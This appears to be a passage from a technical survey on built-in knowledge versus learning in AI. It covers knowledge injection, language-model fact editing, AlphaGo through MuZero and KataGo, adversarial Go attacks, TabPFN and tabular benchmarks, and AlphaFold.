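The general idea has spread widely under the name *symbolic knowledge injection*. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 117 methods, most of them published after 2010 and nearly all for neural networks. They sort the methods into three strategies, which are about equally common. Some methods build the knowledge into the network's structure, as KBANN does. Others add a penalty to the training objective whenever the network breaks a rule, and the rest convert the knowledge into lists of numbers that the network receives as input. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same three strategies.

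A penalty avoids one of KBANN's difficulties, because the designer doesn't have to decide which unit should represent which rule. Training determines how the network satisfies the rules, but the network may satisfy them only approximately, as with symmetries learned through data augmentation.

The limits on what experts can write have changed less. Ciatto and colleagues found that most methods accept either simple if-then rules like KBANN's or knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that each link two things by a relation. Neither supports rules that refer to themselves or structures of unlimited depth. Common neural networks have no loops, so they can only approximate such rules crudely. Many methods also have to replace each variable with every specific case, much as KBANN did with its 120 rules, and the computation required grows quickly.

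Much of this work is also hard to reuse. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for 60 of the 117 methods, and only 11 of those came as reusable libraries. Their review classifies the methods but does not measure how much data they save, so the number of publications is weak evidence that injecting knowledge helps.

Ciatto and colleagues share Towell and Shavlik's view of the readability problem. They write that trained networks "cannot be precisely edited" and that people have to retrain them instead. They propose a loop in which a person extracts rules from a trained network, corrects them, injects the corrected rules and trains again. Because the expert edits the rules rather than the weights, the method depends on how accurately the extracted rules describe the network.

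### Editing single facts in a language model

Research on *knowledge editing* tests whether trained weights can be changed precisely. It studies language models, which are large transformers that learn from text and store many facts in their weights. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the usual task, in which a fact consists of two things and a relation between them, such as "Rome", "is located in" and "Italy". The aim is to change the weights so that the model gives a new answer for one fact, even when someone rephrases the question, while its other facts stay the same.

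This comes closer than KBANN to letting a person set one piece of knowledge at a time, but an algorithm, not the person, calculates the change in the weights from the desired answer.

The seemingly strong early results depended on how researchers scored them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the field's usual scoring with a test closer to real use. It made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model. On one set of questions, the method ROME succeeded on 95.5 percent of edits by the usual scoring and 58.5 percent by the realistic test. On rephrased questions, its score fell from 74.4 to 41.1 percent. Three other methods also lost more than 30 points on the edited facts. The drop was smaller on two older sets of questions, where ROME still succeeded on 74 and 84 percent of edits in the realistic test.

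An expert normally has more than one fact to add, and making several edits is harder than making one. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single edits with a sequence of edits to the same model, a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. ROME scored 57.4 out of 100 on the edited facts for single edits and 0.5 after the sequence. MEMIT, a related method, fell from 32.6 to 0. Both scores after the sequence were below the 3.0 that the unedited model scored on the same questions. A likely reason is that many facts share the same weights, so each new edit disturbs the earlier ones.

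With the method AlphaEdit, the score fell much less, from 37.7 for single edits to 28.1 after the sequence. But the model's score on knowledge that the edits should have left alone fell from 12.6 before editing to 2.4. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the strongest current models may score differently. For the models in these tests, an algorithm can often change a single fact without retraining, so Ciatto and colleagues' claim is too strong for single facts, but it holds for a set of changes as long as Noordewier's list of rules.

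## Go and chess: removing human knowledge and learning from self-play

People have studied Go for thousands of years, so the designer of a Go program has far more expert knowledge to draw on than Noordewier had for DNA. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, described four programs that used less and less of this knowledge without playing any worse. The researchers replaced it with millions of games that the programs played against themselves.

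In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A position typically allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation.

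### What each program left out

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. A convolutional network first trained for about three weeks on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games between strong human players. It learned to predict the human's next move and was right 57 percent of the time. The program then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner.

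AlphaGo received each position as 48 grids of numbers. Most held facts that follow from the rules, such as how many liberties each group has. Two held the results of a tactical calculation about ladders, long chases across the board that end in a capture. Without these added features, the network's accuracy fell only from 57.0 to 55.7 percent, but small differences in accuracy had a large effect on playing strength.

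A Go position keeps its meaning under eight rotations and reflections. AlphaGo's designers used this symmetry for data augmentation but decided against building it into the network's filters. They wrote that building it in can help a small network but hurts a larger one, because it prevents the intermediate filters from detecting specific asymmetric patterns. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

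AlphaGo Zero (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017) started with random weights and no human games. Its input contained only the stones on the board, the recent history and whose turn it was. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. The second match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used the hand-made inputs and fast simulated games of the version that beat Lee Sedol.

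For a closer comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The imitating network remained better at predicting human moves, so AlphaGo Zero had probably found a different way to play. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

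AlphaGo Zero still used the eight symmetries of the Go board. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), dropped them because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack them. AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero, even though the symmetries had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much training data. This shows that a program can do without the symmetries if it plays enough games, but not how many extra games it needs. AlphaZero trained on Go for 13 days, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games.

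Chess was a worse fit than Go for the network's convolutional design. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), explains that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, which suits convolution. In chess, a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used the same convolutional design anyway. After nine hours of training and 44 million games, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Stockfish evaluated positions with features that strong players and programmers had refined over many years, and examined about a thousand times as many positions per second.

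The last program, MuZero, looked ahead using a learned model instead of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained three connected networks. One turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move changes that list, and the third uses the list to predict good moves and the likely winner. The list doesn't have to describe the board, as long as these predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

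MuZero still relied partly on the rules, because the real game supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner at the end.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 29.4 million positions | none | none | none |
| Hand-made inputs | liberties, captures, ladders | none | none beyond the rules | none beyond the rules |
| Board symmetries | used | used | not used | not used |
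| Rules for looking ahead | supplied | supplied | supplied | learned |
| Tree search | built in | built in | built in | built in |
| Convolution | built in | built in | built in | built in |

### How self-play produces training data

AlphaGo Zero's network produces two outputs for each position. The first, p, gives a probability for every move, and the second, v, estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows 1,600 possible lines of play, one at a time. At each position along a line, it chooses the move with the highest value of

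Q + cP√T/(1 + N),

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the probability from the network, N is how often the search has tried the move, T is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried the moves in a position 100 times in total. Move A has P = 0.5, 60 tries and an average result of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.63. Move B has P = 0.1, one try and an average of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.70. The search therefore tries B again, although B has the lower average. If the second try gives the same result, B's score falls to 0.53 and the search returns to A. With this formula, the search spends most of its tries on moves that look good but still tries others occasionally.

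The share of tries that each move received, π, is usually a better guide to the best move than the network's first guess p, because the search has looked at what happens next. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes v a better forecast of the result, and the second moves p towards the choices of the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

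Self-play works from a random start because the rules score every finished game correctly, however badly the program played. A weak network can first learn to judge positions near the end, where little can still change. The search then uses those judgments to choose slightly earlier moves, and further training extends this knowledge towards the opening.

The number of separate games matters a great deal, as AlphaGo's designers had already found. They first used human games to train the network that predicts the winner. Each game contributed about 184 positions, but these all shared one result, and neighbouring positions differed by a single stone. The network memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used self-play to generate 30 million separate games and took one position from each. After training on these positions,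 the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so the memorising had almost stopped.

AlphaGo Zero learned very inefficiently by human standards. A person who played five games of Go a day for 60 years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many in three days. Learning without human knowledge therefore still required a lot of data, but computers could generate it easily.

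### Tasks without a simulator

Self-play needs a program that can determine the result of every action and score it correctly. Board games have one because their rules are complete. So does formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. Schrittwieser and colleagues name robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where no perfect simulator exists. A simulated robot hand may grip a cup that would slip out of a real one, and no program can reliably determine whether a long conversation left someone better off. For the DNA tasks that Towell and Shavlik studied, a computer could generate new sequences, but only laboratory experiments could determine which were promoters.

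MuZero can learn its own simulator, but it needs real experience to do so. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, where it set a new record for average score after 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A version designed to use less data was trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Looking ahead with the learned simulator also helped less in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to a hundred times more search time per move than in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulated lines of play per move, possibly because its predictions were less accurate.

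In areas like robotics and medicine, the number of examples is limited, so built-in knowledge can save data as well as computer time. A robot can't practise for ten years before it is put to use, and a patient can't take a thousand alternative drugs to show which one is best.

### KataGo: putting some knowledge back

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tested whether Go knowledge still helps a program learn, which AlphaZero's results could call into question. The test used KataGo, an open-source program that also starts from random play and uses no human games. KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years, and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 processor-years. Wu also estimated a saving of about a factor of 50 based on the total amount of network computation.

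Wu then removed one improvement at a time in shorter training runs of about two days. The last column of the table shows how much more training the program needed to reach the same strength without that improvement.

| Improvement | Specific to Go? | Extra training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick searches for most moves, so that the program finishes more games | no | 1.37 times |
| Forced tries of unlikely moves, removed from the training targets if they turn out badly | no | 1.25 times |
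| Layers that summarise the whole board | no | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | no | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | yes | 1.65 times |
| Inputs for liberties, ladders and safe areas, and two endgame shortcuts | yes | 1.55 times |

The four general improvements multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. The saving over ELF OpenGo is more than five times as large. Wu attributes some of the gap to differences in software and equipment. The combined factor is also probably too low, because several improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended.

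The largest factor, 1.65, came from changing what the network had to predict. An ordinary self-play game gives it one bit of information about who won, so if Black lost because of a mistake in one corner, the network needs many games to work out which part of the board was responsible. KataGo also learns to predict who owns each of the 361 points at the end of the game, so training directly corrects its judgment of that corner. Wu suggests doing the same on other tasks whenever the final answer is a sum or combination of smaller results.

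The layers that summarise the whole board loosen convolution's assumption of locality. Small filters need many layers to carry information across the board, but a distant threat can affect the best move in Go, especially in a *ko*, a repeated capture that players fight over by making threats elsewhere. The large benefit from these layers suggests that strict locality made the earlier programs somewhat less efficient, even though Go suits convolution well.

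The DNA rules in KBANN put the network at a disadvantage once it had enough examples, but KataGo's ownership targets were still helping at the end of Wu's short runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. A likely reason for the difference is that the DNA rules were approximate, while the rules of Go determine exactly who owns a point. More games cannot reveal an error in the ownership targets, although they could eventually make them unnecessary.

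### A weakness in the self-play data

Self-play provides correct results only for positions that come up in the program's own games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that this can leave large gaps in what the program learns. The paper describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which by then had far more training than Wu's original version. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was too weak to beat human amateurs.

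In the best-known form of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. The weakness remained even when KataGo's search followed ten million lines of play for each move. One of the researchers also learned to beat strong Go programs by using the attack by hand.

Convolution seemed a possible cause, since a small filter covers only a short piece of a ring at a time. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. The program played at a professional level and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained further against it, and it misjudged ring positions on boards as small as 11×11.

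Without further training, the original attacker won only 2.5 percent of games against the transformer. This is weak evidence that the transformer's architecture protected it, because the attacker had done about as badly against other convolutional programs, such as ELF OpenGo, when it wasn't retrained. The transformer still had the weakness, in a somewhat different form. The adapted attacks against it had small groups inside the ring and little open space on the board.

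A more plausible cause is the training data. Two strong copies of the program seldom let a large ring form and then fight over it, so the network gets few chances to learn how such fights end. The 2024 study also found that training KataGo on ring positions protected it against the known attack, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it. A human player who understands liberties can count them around a ring of any shape. KataGo received the number of liberties as an input, but only up to three, and its training had not given it a reliable method for handling such rings.

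### Sutton and Marcus on built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued from decades of AI research that general methods that make use of computing power are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). His argument depends on the falling cost of computation. If a researcher's computing power were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computing power becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommends two general methods, search and learning.

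In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind overstated its claim that its Go programs started from a blank slate, and that AI "needs greater attention to innateness". The programs' designers built in the tree search and the convolutional wiring rather than having the programs learn them from data.

The Go results support Marcus's claim that the search is important. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the full program was rated 5,185, but the same network without search was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning three games in four.

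Sutton's best reply is that search is one of the methods his essay recommends. Search contains no knowledge of Go, and DeepMind used nearly the same search for chess, shogi and, with MuZero, video games. DeepMind also removed the human games, the hand-made inputs, the symmetries and part of the rules without making the programs weaker.

Marcus can answer that this leaves open which general structures to build in. The paper's candidates include ways of representing objects, places and causes, which would apply to many tasks, as search does. Board games are also an unusually favourable case for learning without innate structure, because their perfect simulators remove the data shortage that such structure is supposed to help with.

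The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that convolution is itself a product of human ingenuity, so people have moved their effort from designing features to designing networks. He thinks a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including that effort.

KataGo provides some evidence for each side. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 2.6 in less than three years, which matches the saving from KataGo's Go knowledge. Sutton would expect the knowledge to lose its value in this way, but a small laboratory that wants a strong program now gets the saving immediately. The results also suggest a limit to Sutton's argument, because human knowledge holds a program back when it is wrong or prevents the program from learning something better, and KataGo's ownership targets do neither.

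Sutton and Marcus returned to the question in 2025, when the debate had moved on to language models. In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience because human data would not take them far enough. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton said that language models rely heavily on human knowledge and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the interview, though he still wants more built-in structure and Sutton wants less. Developers have meanwhile trained language models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer much as the rules of Go determine the winner.

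## Data tables: why tree models beat neural networks, and how TabPFN learned a prior

A Go program can generate as many correctly scored games as it needs, but a hospital that wants to predict strokes has only its own patients' records. It usually keeps them in a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. For years, neural networks made worse predictions from such tables than much simpler programs based on decision trees.

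Tables lack most of the regularities that help neural networks elsewhere. Columns differ in meaning and scale, so a 5 for potassium is unrelated to a 5 for number of children. Column order is arbitrary, so a convolution has no meaningful neighbourhoods to use. The right answer often changes abruptly at a threshold, such as the age at which a pension starts. Many tables are also small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that 76 percent of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

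A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes/no questions, each about one column, such as "is the patient over 65?", and gives a new row the typical label of the training rows with the same answers. Ensembles combine hundreds of trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while gradient-boosting programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost train each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

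### The 2022 comparison

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, collected 45 tables on subjects such as house prices, credit and particle physics. They left out tables with fewer than about 3,000 rows and tables where a simple linear formula did nearly as well as stronger methods. They also removed missing values and used at most 10,000 rows for training in the main comparison.

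The study compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks, including a plain fully connected network and two transformers designed for tables. It tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each method on each table. The trees were more accurate however many combinations were tried. The gap was wider on tables with columns that hold categories, such as blood group, but most of it remained on tables with only numbers.

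Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the tables to find out why the trees did better. In the first test, they replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which smooths out abrupt changes. Even light smoothing made the trees markedly less accurate but barely affected the networks, which had evidently learned little of the fine detail it removed. A tree's predictions are constant within each region and can change abruptly at the border, whereas ordinary training biases a network towards smooth functions.

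The second test concerned useless columns. A boosted-tree model lost little accuracy without the less important half of the columns, so typical tables contain many that hardly matter. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between trees and fully connected networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it. A tree chooses the column for each question by how well it separates the labels, so it rarely picks noise. A fully connected network starts with a random weight on every column and has to learn from the data which columns to ignore.

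### Rotating the columns

The third test used the rotations from the proof about fully connected networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced every column with a weighted sum of all the columns, using the same weights for training and test rows. A fully connected network with shortcuts between its layers kept its accuracy, as the proof suggests. The trees lost so much accuracy that the networks outperformed them.

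Rotation hurts trees because each question in a tree compares a single column with a threshold. Suppose a patient needs treatment whenever their blood pressure is above some level, whatever their age. A tree can express this rule with one question. After a 45-degree rotation of the two columns, the border between the two groups runs diagonally. The tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If the border joins opposite corners of a square, and the tree divides the square into k vertical strips and cuts each at the best height, it mislabels 1/(4k) of the area. Getting this down to 1 percent takes 25 strips and 49 questions, and every strip needs its own training rows. Rotating 20 columns together is worse, because the border then depends on all 20.

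Each first-layer unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of all the columns, so a diagonal border is no harder for the network to learn than an upright one. But the network also gains nothing from receiving the data in its original columns, although "age" and "weight" are more useful quantities than random mixtures of the two. It has to learn the original directions before it can discard a useless column. Andrew Ng's 2004 proof implies that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

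The transformers in the comparison process each column separately before combining them, which breaks the rotation symmetry. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that this is part of why processing the columns separately helps.

Their tests explain the advantage of trees over networks that start from random weights and train on one table. That advantage has since mostly disappeared. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tables, improved networks such as RealMLP and TabM matched or beat boosted trees. A bigger change came from networks that first train on millions of other tables.

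### Averaging over possible explanations

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, started from a formula in Bayesian statistics. Let D be a table of labelled rows, x a new row and y its unknown label. Let φ stand for a data-generating process, a complete recipe that could have produced the table. The ideal prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ, where p(φ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) p(φ).

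This is a weighted average of the predictions of all possible processes. The weight of each process is its *prior* probability p(φ), which measures how plausible it was before anyone looked at the table, multiplied by p(D | φ), the probability that it would produce the table's labels. The prior is an inductive bias expressed as a probability distribution.

Suppose there are only three candidate processes for a disease. In the first, high blood pressure indicates the disease correctly 90 percent of the time. In the second, old age indicates it with the same accuracy, and in the third, the disease strikes half of all patients at random. Their prior probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 percent. In a table of four patients, blood pressure gives the right answer for all four and age for two. The processes would produce these four labels with probabilities 0.9⁴ = 0.656, 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 and 0.5⁴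 = 0.0625. Multiplying these by the priors and rescaling the results to sum to 100 percent gives weights of 94.3, 1.2 and 4.5 percent. For a young patient with high blood pressure, the three processes predict the disease with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.87.

Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a realistic range of processes, so Müller and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate it. Each training step draws a process from the prior, uses it to generate an artificial table, and hides the labels of some rows. The transformer receives the table and predicts the hidden labels. Training reduces −log q, where q is the probability the transformer gave to the correct label.

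Müller and colleagues proved that this quantity is lowest when the transformer's predictions equal the ideal average. In the three-process example, the fifth patient has the disease in 87 percent of the artificial tables that contain the same four labelled patients and the same fifth patient. The transformer receives the same input for all these tables, so its best forecast is 0.87. Müller and colleagues also tested the method on a family of priors for which the exact answer is known, and the transformer's predictions were almost identical to it.

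After this training, the weights stay fixed, even when someone uses the network on a real table. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass.

### Tables made from random causes

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, built a prior meant to resemble real tables, based mainly on *structural causal models*, which compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise. For example, age and smoking might determine blood pressure, which in turn affects stroke risk. Their program drew a random network of causes, favoring small networks, and assigned a random function to each link. It then fed in noise to produce the rows, and picked some variables as columns and one as the label. The label could be a cause of a column, as a disease causes its symptoms.

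The choice of prior affected the results. In a smaller experiment, Hollmann and colleagues measured the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. That chance was 0.881 after training on tables from causal models and 0.865 after training on tables from random neural networks alone.

The first TabPFN trained on about 9 million artificial tables. It handled up to 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, and beat boosted trees on 18 real tables within those limits. When its developers repeated the rotation test, TabPFN did only slightly worse on rotated columns, while LightGBM lost most of its accuracy. TabPFN was nearly unaffected by rotation, so useless columns hurt its accuracy, as Grinsztajn and colleagues had found with fully connected networks. On its worst table it scored about 0.98, while most other methods scored close to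 1.0. It reached 1.0 when given only the five most important columns.

As a remedy, the 2022 paper proposed putting more useless columns into the artificial tables. The 2025 version does this by sometimes generating several separate networks of causes, so that columns from a network without the label are useless for predicting it. The new generator also produces missing values and categories, and some of its links are small decision trees, which create abrupt thresholds. The resulting model was robust to added useless columns and could approximate a step function well. The new architecture may account for part of this improvement, since the designers changed it and the generator at the same time.

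In the new architecture, each table cell is represented by its own list of numbers. Each layer updates every cell, first using the other cells in its row, then those in its column. The transformer therefore has some built-in structure, because the order of the rows doesn't affect its output and the order of the columns affects it very little.

### What the 2025 version achieved

The main models each trained for two weeks on eight graphics processors, using about 130 million artificial tables. These tables had at most 2,048 training rows and 160 columns, but the models worked on real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

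Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification tables, where the task is to predict a category, and 28 regression tables, where it is to predict a number. They rescaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with its default settings, compared with 0.822 for CatBoost after up to four hours of tuning. On regression, the averages were 0.923 and 0.875. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per table for classification and 4.8 for regression. It also did better than the other methods on the benchmark where Grinsztajn and colleagues had found that trees were best.

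Rescaling exaggerates small differences on tables where all the methods do about equally well. The difference in data needed is easier to interpret. With half the training rows, TabPFN matched the accuracy that default CatBoost reached with all of them.

TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make a single prediction from a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, about a thousand times longer than CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues also wrote that trees would probably do better on larger tables and when the number to be predicted changes very irregularly.

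### Successors and rivals

*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company Prior Labs, lists the largest tables on which each version of TabPFN matched or beat the best methods of its time.

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN, second version (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3 with fewer rows | 100,000 | 2,000 |
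| TabPFN-3 with the fewest rows | 1,000 | 20,000 |

TabPFN-3 still trains only on artificial tables. On real tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. To handle so many rows, it no longer compares individual cells across rows and instead compresses each row into a single list of numbers first. For tables with more than 100,000 rows and too many columns, it fits a small tree model to choose which columns to use.

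Other groups have built similar models. TabPFN-3 takes much of its architecture from *TabICLv2*, an open model presented in 2026. Google introduced TabFM in June (Kong and Das, *Introducing TabFM*, 2026), and NVIDIA (2026) followed with Kumo Tabular in September. In November, Amazon's Mitra-v2 took the lead among single models on the TabArena benchmark, according to *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026).

Tests in particular fields are less one-sided. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found that Google's model predicted whether firms' earnings would rise or fall more accurately than several tree models, although some tree models were faster. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Models like TabPFN were the strongest group, but trees and tuned fully connected networks remained competitive and often did best when computing time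 was limited. On clinical predictions, the two approaches performed equally well, according to *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

### The generator as expert knowledge

TabPFN relies on expert knowledge even though its training involves no facts about strokes or credit. People wrote the program that generates the artificial tables, and its design reflects their beliefs about real ones, for instance that simple causes are common and many columns are useless. Hollmann and colleagues also chose the generator's settings by checking how well the trained models did on a set of real tables, kept separate from the test tables, so some information about real data entered the prior directly.

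Later developers have found that improving the generator produces better models. Amazon credits Mitra-v2's gains to a wider mix of artificial tables, and TabICLv2's developers list a more varied generator first among their improvements. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes another set of models trained this way, notes that the method works on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones, as Ebtekar and colleagues argued for pretraining in general.

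The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the method less useful. Writing a generator is also an easier way to supply knowledge than setting weights. KBANN left experts no way to record how sure they were of each condition. By contrast, whoever writes a generator can make some kinds of table common and others rare, and training sets the weights accordingly. The data in a real table can also outweigh a mistaken preference, because the prior spreads its probability over many processes. But if the generator never produces anything like the true process, more rows only lead the network to the closest process that the generator does produce.

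TabPFN's saving in data depends on earlier training with 130 million artificial tables, which come to more than 100 billion rows at roughly 1,000 rows per table. Someone with 500 patients benefits from that training without having to repeat it. A program generated the rows, so producing them took only computing time.

### Large tables and shifted tables

A prior matters less as a table grows. In the example with three processes, doubling the number of patients while keeping the same pattern reduces the random process's weight from 4.5 to about 0.5 percent. With enough rows, a learner that starts with a poorer prior can catch up and can also fit details that the generator never produced.

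*Beyond IID* (2026) tested this with a benchmark called BeyondArena, which includes large tables and two kinds of shift between training and test rows. In grouped tables, the test rows come from a group absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. In temporal tables, they come from a later period. Open models like TabPFN did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger or grouped tables.

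Results vary a lot from table to table. *FTFM* (2026) gives the errors on all 98 BeyondArena classification tables. On a table about employees' access rights at Amazon, TabPFN-3 had an error of 0.149 and CatBoost 0.113. On a table from American Express with about a million rows, the errors were 0.062 for TabPFN-3, 0.056 for CatBoost and 0.055 for RealMLP. TabPFN-3 did better on a table of bank customers, with an error of 0.124 against 0.129 for both CatBoost and RealMLP.

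*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September report on the newest version, says that tuned ensembles of fully connected networks are still the most accurate on large, grouped and temporal tables, though by a much smaller margin than before. Ordinary networks lost to trees in 2022, but they are now the strongest competitors on large tables. They have many rows to learn from there, and their designs and tuning have improved since 2022.

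The temporal tables in BeyondArena also tend to be large, which makes it hard to tell whether the shift or the size causes the difficulty. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods even on grouped and temporal data, which suggests that size is the main problem. For some of the grouped tables, however, its developers gave the model each row's group, which departs slightly from the benchmark's procedure.

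## Protein structure: what AlphaFold 3 removed from AlphaFold 2

TabPFN's developers could write a program that generates artificial tables, but no program can generate correct protein structures from the laws of physics with a reasonable amount of computation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that simulations of folding work only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids, whereas many proteins have several hundred.

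The other source of correct answers is laboratory work, which takes months to years for each structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports known structures for about 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences, so few of the available inputs have labels.

AlphaFold 2, developed by Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, was the first program to predict most protein structures nearly as accurately as experiments measure them. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on newly solved structures, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best program had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 contained a great deal of built-in knowledge about evolution, geometry and chemistry, and later programs have left out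 more and more of it.

### What AlphaFold 2 built in

Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes even though their sequences differ. If a change at position 20 tends to come with a change at position 85, the amino acids at those positions probably touch, because a change in one can disrupt the contact unless the other changes to match. AlphaFold 2 searched databases containing more than two billion sequences for relatives of the protein and lined them up in rows to form a *multiple sequence alignment*. The network took the alignment itself as input and learned to find these paired changes.

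Accuracy depended heavily on the alignment. It fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improved little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues also tested removing two of the largest databases from the search. Removing either one lowered the average score by less than one point, and removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, on a scale of 100 that roughly measures the share of residues in the right place.

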